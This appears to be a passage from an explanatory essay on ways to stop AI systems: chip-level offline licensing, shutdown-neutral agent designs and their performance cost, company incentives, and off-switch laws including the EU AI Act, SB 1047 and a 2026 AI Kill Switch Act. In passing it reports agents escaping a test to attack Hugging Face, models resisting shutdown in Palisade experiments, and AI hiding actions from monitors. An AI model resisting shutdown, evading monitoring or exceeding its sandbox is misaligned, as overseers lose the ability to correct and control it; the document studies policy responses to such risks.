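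Some researchers would build the means of stopping AI systems into the chips that run them. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a scheme called offline licensing. The chip counts how much it has computed. When it has used up its licence, it stops or slows down until it receives a new one, signed with a cryptographic key that only the licensing authority holds. Unlike a company's own off switch, offline licensing could stop or slow copies of a model that the company no longer controls, provided they ran on such chips.

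That condition is hard to meet. Chips already sold don't have the feature, and smaller models can run on them for years. An owner with physical access to a chip might also defeat its licence, as researchers have done with sealed server memory. The chipmakers' main customers also have a reason to object. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches in its chips would be a gift to hackers, and a hospital or a foreign government might well prefer a chip that nobody else can turn off. People who buy sealed crypto agents likewise want agents that the seller can't turn off.

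### The safety tax

Thorstad objects to designs like Thornley's because a neutral agent does its best for each length of time it might run, but ignores the fact that it could often achieve more by running longer. He compares it to someone who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that in both cases he will be glad to have kept the money, so he doesn't pay. This person overlooks the fact that paying affects whether he goes to jail.

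In one of the grid worlds, a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 4, while an agent that chooses at random gets 3 on average, or 25% less. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the long run offers more. That is true of the total value lost, but as a share of what the agent could have collected, the loss can't exceed half when there are two run lengths. With ten lengths, it could reach nine-tenths if only the longest was worth anything.

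Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness omits this loss. Thornley's better reply is that an agent working in the world would seldom choose between lengths at random. It would follow Neutrality, so the loss would depend on the job. In the legal example, the neutral agent scores 5.1 on average instead of 5.5, about 7% less.

The loss could be much larger in some ordinary situations. For example, an agent might be running on a laptop that has a 90% chance of running out of battery. Its work will score 1 if the battery runs out and 10 if it doesn't. Plugging in the laptop takes a moment, which lowers either score by 0.1, but it cuts the chance of running out to 5%. This raises the expected score from 1.9 to about 9.5, but a neutral agent won't do it. The developer could make keeping the battery charged part of the task, but would have to do the same for every other kind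 of upkeep the owner wants, and each addition gives the agent another approved way of staying on.

Training suffers much less. The neutral grid-world agents overtook the ordinary ones within a tenth of the training time, and the language models needed no extra training problems. The main drawback is therefore that the finished agent can do less, which customers will notice.

Thorstad concludes that developers should find out how serious the problem is before accepting such a loss of performance. If agents will accept a clear request to stop whenever continuing would be catastrophic, neutrality reduces performance unnecessarily. He may be right, but developers have to choose a design before anyone has settled the question. Both sides should worry about Thornley's point that if the only agents that accept shutdown are bad at their jobs, developers may build useful ones that don't accept it.

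The hypothetical company that could gain $10 billion from a release or lose its entire $100 billion illustrates how that decision might go. Suppose a safer design cuts the chance of losing control from 1% to 0.5%.

- The company's expected gain rises from $8.9 billion to $9.45 billion, so the design is worth $0.55 billion to it.
- For everyone together, who would lose over $5 trillion in a disaster, it is worth about $26 billion.

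The company will adopt the design if it costs $0.3 billion and refuse it if it costs $1 billion, even though the benefit to the world would still far exceed the higher price. Competition further reduces what the company will pay. If its agent performs 7% worse than a rival's, it may lose far more than 7% of its customers, since most of them will buy the better one. This is a good reason to expect written rules and emergency procedures to spread quickly, and neutral or shutdown-seeking agents to go unused outside research unless somebody makes them much cheaper.

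The limit also depends on how likely the company thinks it is to lose control. If it put the chance at 5% instead of 1%, halving that chance would be worth $2.75 billion to it, five times as much. This may be why OpenAI paid for wider monitoring only after the July attack.

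## Laws that require an off switch

The hypothetical company turned down a $1 billion safety design because the design was worth only $0.55 billion to it. A fine of more than $0.45 billion for leaving the design out would have made the safer system the cheaper choice. Few governments have tried anything like this. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in seven of them:

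| Law | What it can stop | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | Supplier builds the switch, user's staff press it |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Systems that threaten life or health | Head of any central government agency |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Systems involved in a serious incident | Developers, suppliers and state agencies |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Breaches of safety duties | Science minister, after an investigation |
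| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, and services that won't remove it | Suppliers and regulators |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Services with a major security threat | Suppliers and regulators |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A customer's licence, if it disables labels on AI-made content | Supplier |

Only the first three deal with a running AI system. One of them, Korea's older law, lets an agency head demand an emergency shutdown, but the science minister can only recommend that developers build in a way to carry one out.

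Company policies don't make up for what the laws leave out. Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but none commits the company to being able to stop a model that is already running.

### Europe's stop button

The EU clause covers high-risk systems, including those used for hiring or credit scoring and those built into products such as medical devices. The supplier must let a person "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. The organisation using the system chooses who may press the button, and no public authority can press it. The organisation must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

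The clause doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

It also doesn't cover many of the systems that matter here, since a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it is capable. The European Commission can instead make a company restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose model behind such an agent, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

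Perez points out that the duty to provide the button can also fall on the wrong company. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its supplier. The original developer may still be running the model, so the duty can pass to a firm that is less able to stop it. The Act also doesn't define a "safe state". If an agent stops halfway through a transfer, the money may have left one account without reaching the other.

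### California's "full shutdown"

In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of a training run, the model and every derivative they controlled. They would also have had to state in advance when they would do so. Perez notes that the bill extended the duty to operators of large computing clusters, who could have shut down a customer's system if the customer refused to.

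Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would not have reached copies that other people had downloaded.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a national version on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The draft that Lieu posted of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies only if a system and its operator pass two tests:

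- Training the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test could exempt new models. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the test counts each model's revenue separately, the law would not cover a company's newest and least understood system until at least the January after its release. If the test combines revenue from all of a company's models, OpenAI easily earns enough to be covered.

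A covered company would have to be able to stop its system producing output, cut off users, suspend a suspicious account and shut the system down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.
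- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security found that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would check that the company had obeyed. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

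A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model before any harm occurs, if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Would it have covered Hugging Face?

The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as a case their bill should address, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports. It probably would not have qualified:

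| Condition | Research model (about 95% of the agents) | GPT-5.6 Sol (the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million of training compute | Probably | Probably |
| Available to customers | No | Yes, from about 9 July |
| $500 million in revenue the year before | No | Only if earlier models count |
| Incident outside a structured test | Arguable | Arguable |

The bill wouldn't cover the research model, because OpenAI never sold it. Whether it covers Sol depends partly on its exemption for anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) OpenAI could say that its agents were taking a test throughout. The government could reply that Hugging Face was never part of the test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which this no longer was once agents had reached the internet.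 But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have to decide.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt. The department could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but the draft does not let it widen the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the exemption.

Without an exemption for testing, every model that resisted shutdown in an experiment like Palisade's could create an incident to report, and companies might respond by testing less. Congress could limit the exemption to the behaviour that a test is meant to provoke. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to report some safety incidents, have an exemption of this kind for models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking inside a sealed environment,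 so similar wording would not have exempted a break-in at another company.

Even full coverage would not have stopped the attack. Nobody knew whose agents they were until after Hugging Face had cut them off, so the department would not have known which company to give orders to. A duty to keep a working switch might have helped afterwards, when OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every version of the research model. But the bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

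### What the fines would change

A company that broke the rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. That is about $110 million a day, so the fines would be at most about 2% and 18% of its daily revenue. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, equal to 600 days of the smaller American fine at its maximum.

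A company could lose more than $20 million a day by obeying an order to shut down its main product. The fine for disobeying might not be enough on its own to make it comply, but defying the order would be very public, and the government could also take the company to court.

The smaller fine gives companies a better reason to build the switch in the first place. It comes to $730 million a year, presumably much more than a developer that runs a model on its own servers would spend to set up these basic controls.

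A law requiring only an off switch would do little to encourage the more expensive designs. A company could comply without training its agents to accept shutdown, as long as it had a way to cut them off. If Congress required such training and set the same fine, the hypothetical company would choose the $1 billion design, because refusing it would cost $0.55 billion in added risk and $0.73 billion in the first year's fines. But checking what an agent prefers would be much harder for inspectors than testing a switch, which they can do by using it.

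Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a legal minimum would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might meet the requirement and then stop competing on safety. That could happen with safety features that customers notice, but companies hardly compete over whether an agent can be stopped in a rare emergency.

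### Prospects in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, and no American law requires an AI company to keep an off switch. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, or he will have to introduce it again. His chances should improve then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will hold the majority. Moran, his Republican partner, will co-chair the new AI safety caucus. They would still need the signature of a president who prefers voluntary rules, or enough votes to override his veto.

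In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more drastic bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. It would also create a federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

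Until that agency was running and had set its rules, nobody could train or modify a system that used at least 10²⁵ computing operations in training, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports. The leading models passed that level in 2023. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The threat of prison would change a developer's incentives far more than a daily fine, since executives would have to serve the sentence themselves.

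### A stop that worked

The US government has already stopped a company's AI models without a law requiring an off switch. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of an export control, a rule about which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees.

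Officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it obeyed the same day. It restored access in stages after training a filter to block the technique.

The order worked because one known company controlled access to the models and was willing to comply. If Anthropic had published the models' parameters, cutting off its own customers would have left every downloaded copy running. Officials would have had to find everyone who held a copy, including many people abroad. The Kill Switch Act has the same limitation, and it also exempts non-commercial use.

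An agent built to have no owner is even harder to shut down, because there is nobody to order to do it. Officials would have to go to whoever rents it computing power, and start again if it moved to another provider. Perez finds that no law in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply, and he proposes emergency powers over this infrastructure.

### Disruption, divided authority and foreign rivals

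If a hospital or a bank depends on an AI system, stopping it suddenly can do more damage than the fault that prompted the stop. SB 1047 would have required developers to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, and the Kill Switch Act would require the department to weigh it when writing its rules. The department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving users to a backup. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its customers could use those instead.

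That answer is good as long as customers keep an alternative ready, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't require them to. The more they rely on one model, the less willing any official will be to stop it.

Thierer also expects the government to misuse the power. The June order gives him some support, since Anthropic received no details of the security concern. The sponsors can reply that the bill limits orders to defined incidents and requires a report to Congress on each one. Anthropic favours a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The bill hardly meets that standard, since the Secretary can reject an appeal by ignoring it for five days, so preventing misuse would depend largely on the courts.

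Another objection is that nobody has authority over an entire agent. Its model may run on one company's servers and the program that directs it on another's. If the developer stops the model, instructions already sent may still take effect, and the customer can connect the program to a different model. Perez also notes that a June 2026 executive order divides AI security among five American officials without putting any of them in charge.

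The Kill Switch Act would at least name one official who could give an order and one company that had to confirm it had obeyed. Perez doubts that a single authority could manage every point where an agent might be stopped, so he would require whoever controls each point to be able to stop the agent there. His incident data only partly support this approach. Some of the agents that nobody stopped had no working way to be halted, but in more than half of the cases where nobody stopped the agent, somebody already had the power to do so. His requirement would also need a capable regulator. The cybersecurity agency that would run the Kill Switch scheme may be short of people, and in November Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Congress to make sure it had enough staff and money, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

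Critics also say that American rules would hold back American companies while foreign rivals carried on. This is a weak objection to an off switch, which costs little and doesn't slow research. Some of those rivals already face similar rules, since Chinese regulators can order companies to suspend an AI service.

The objection is much stronger against the pause in the superintelligence bill, which would stop American developers from training advanced models while the government staffed a new department and wrote its rules. Sanders and Casar reply that the United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Export controls might slow some rivals, but the pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one.
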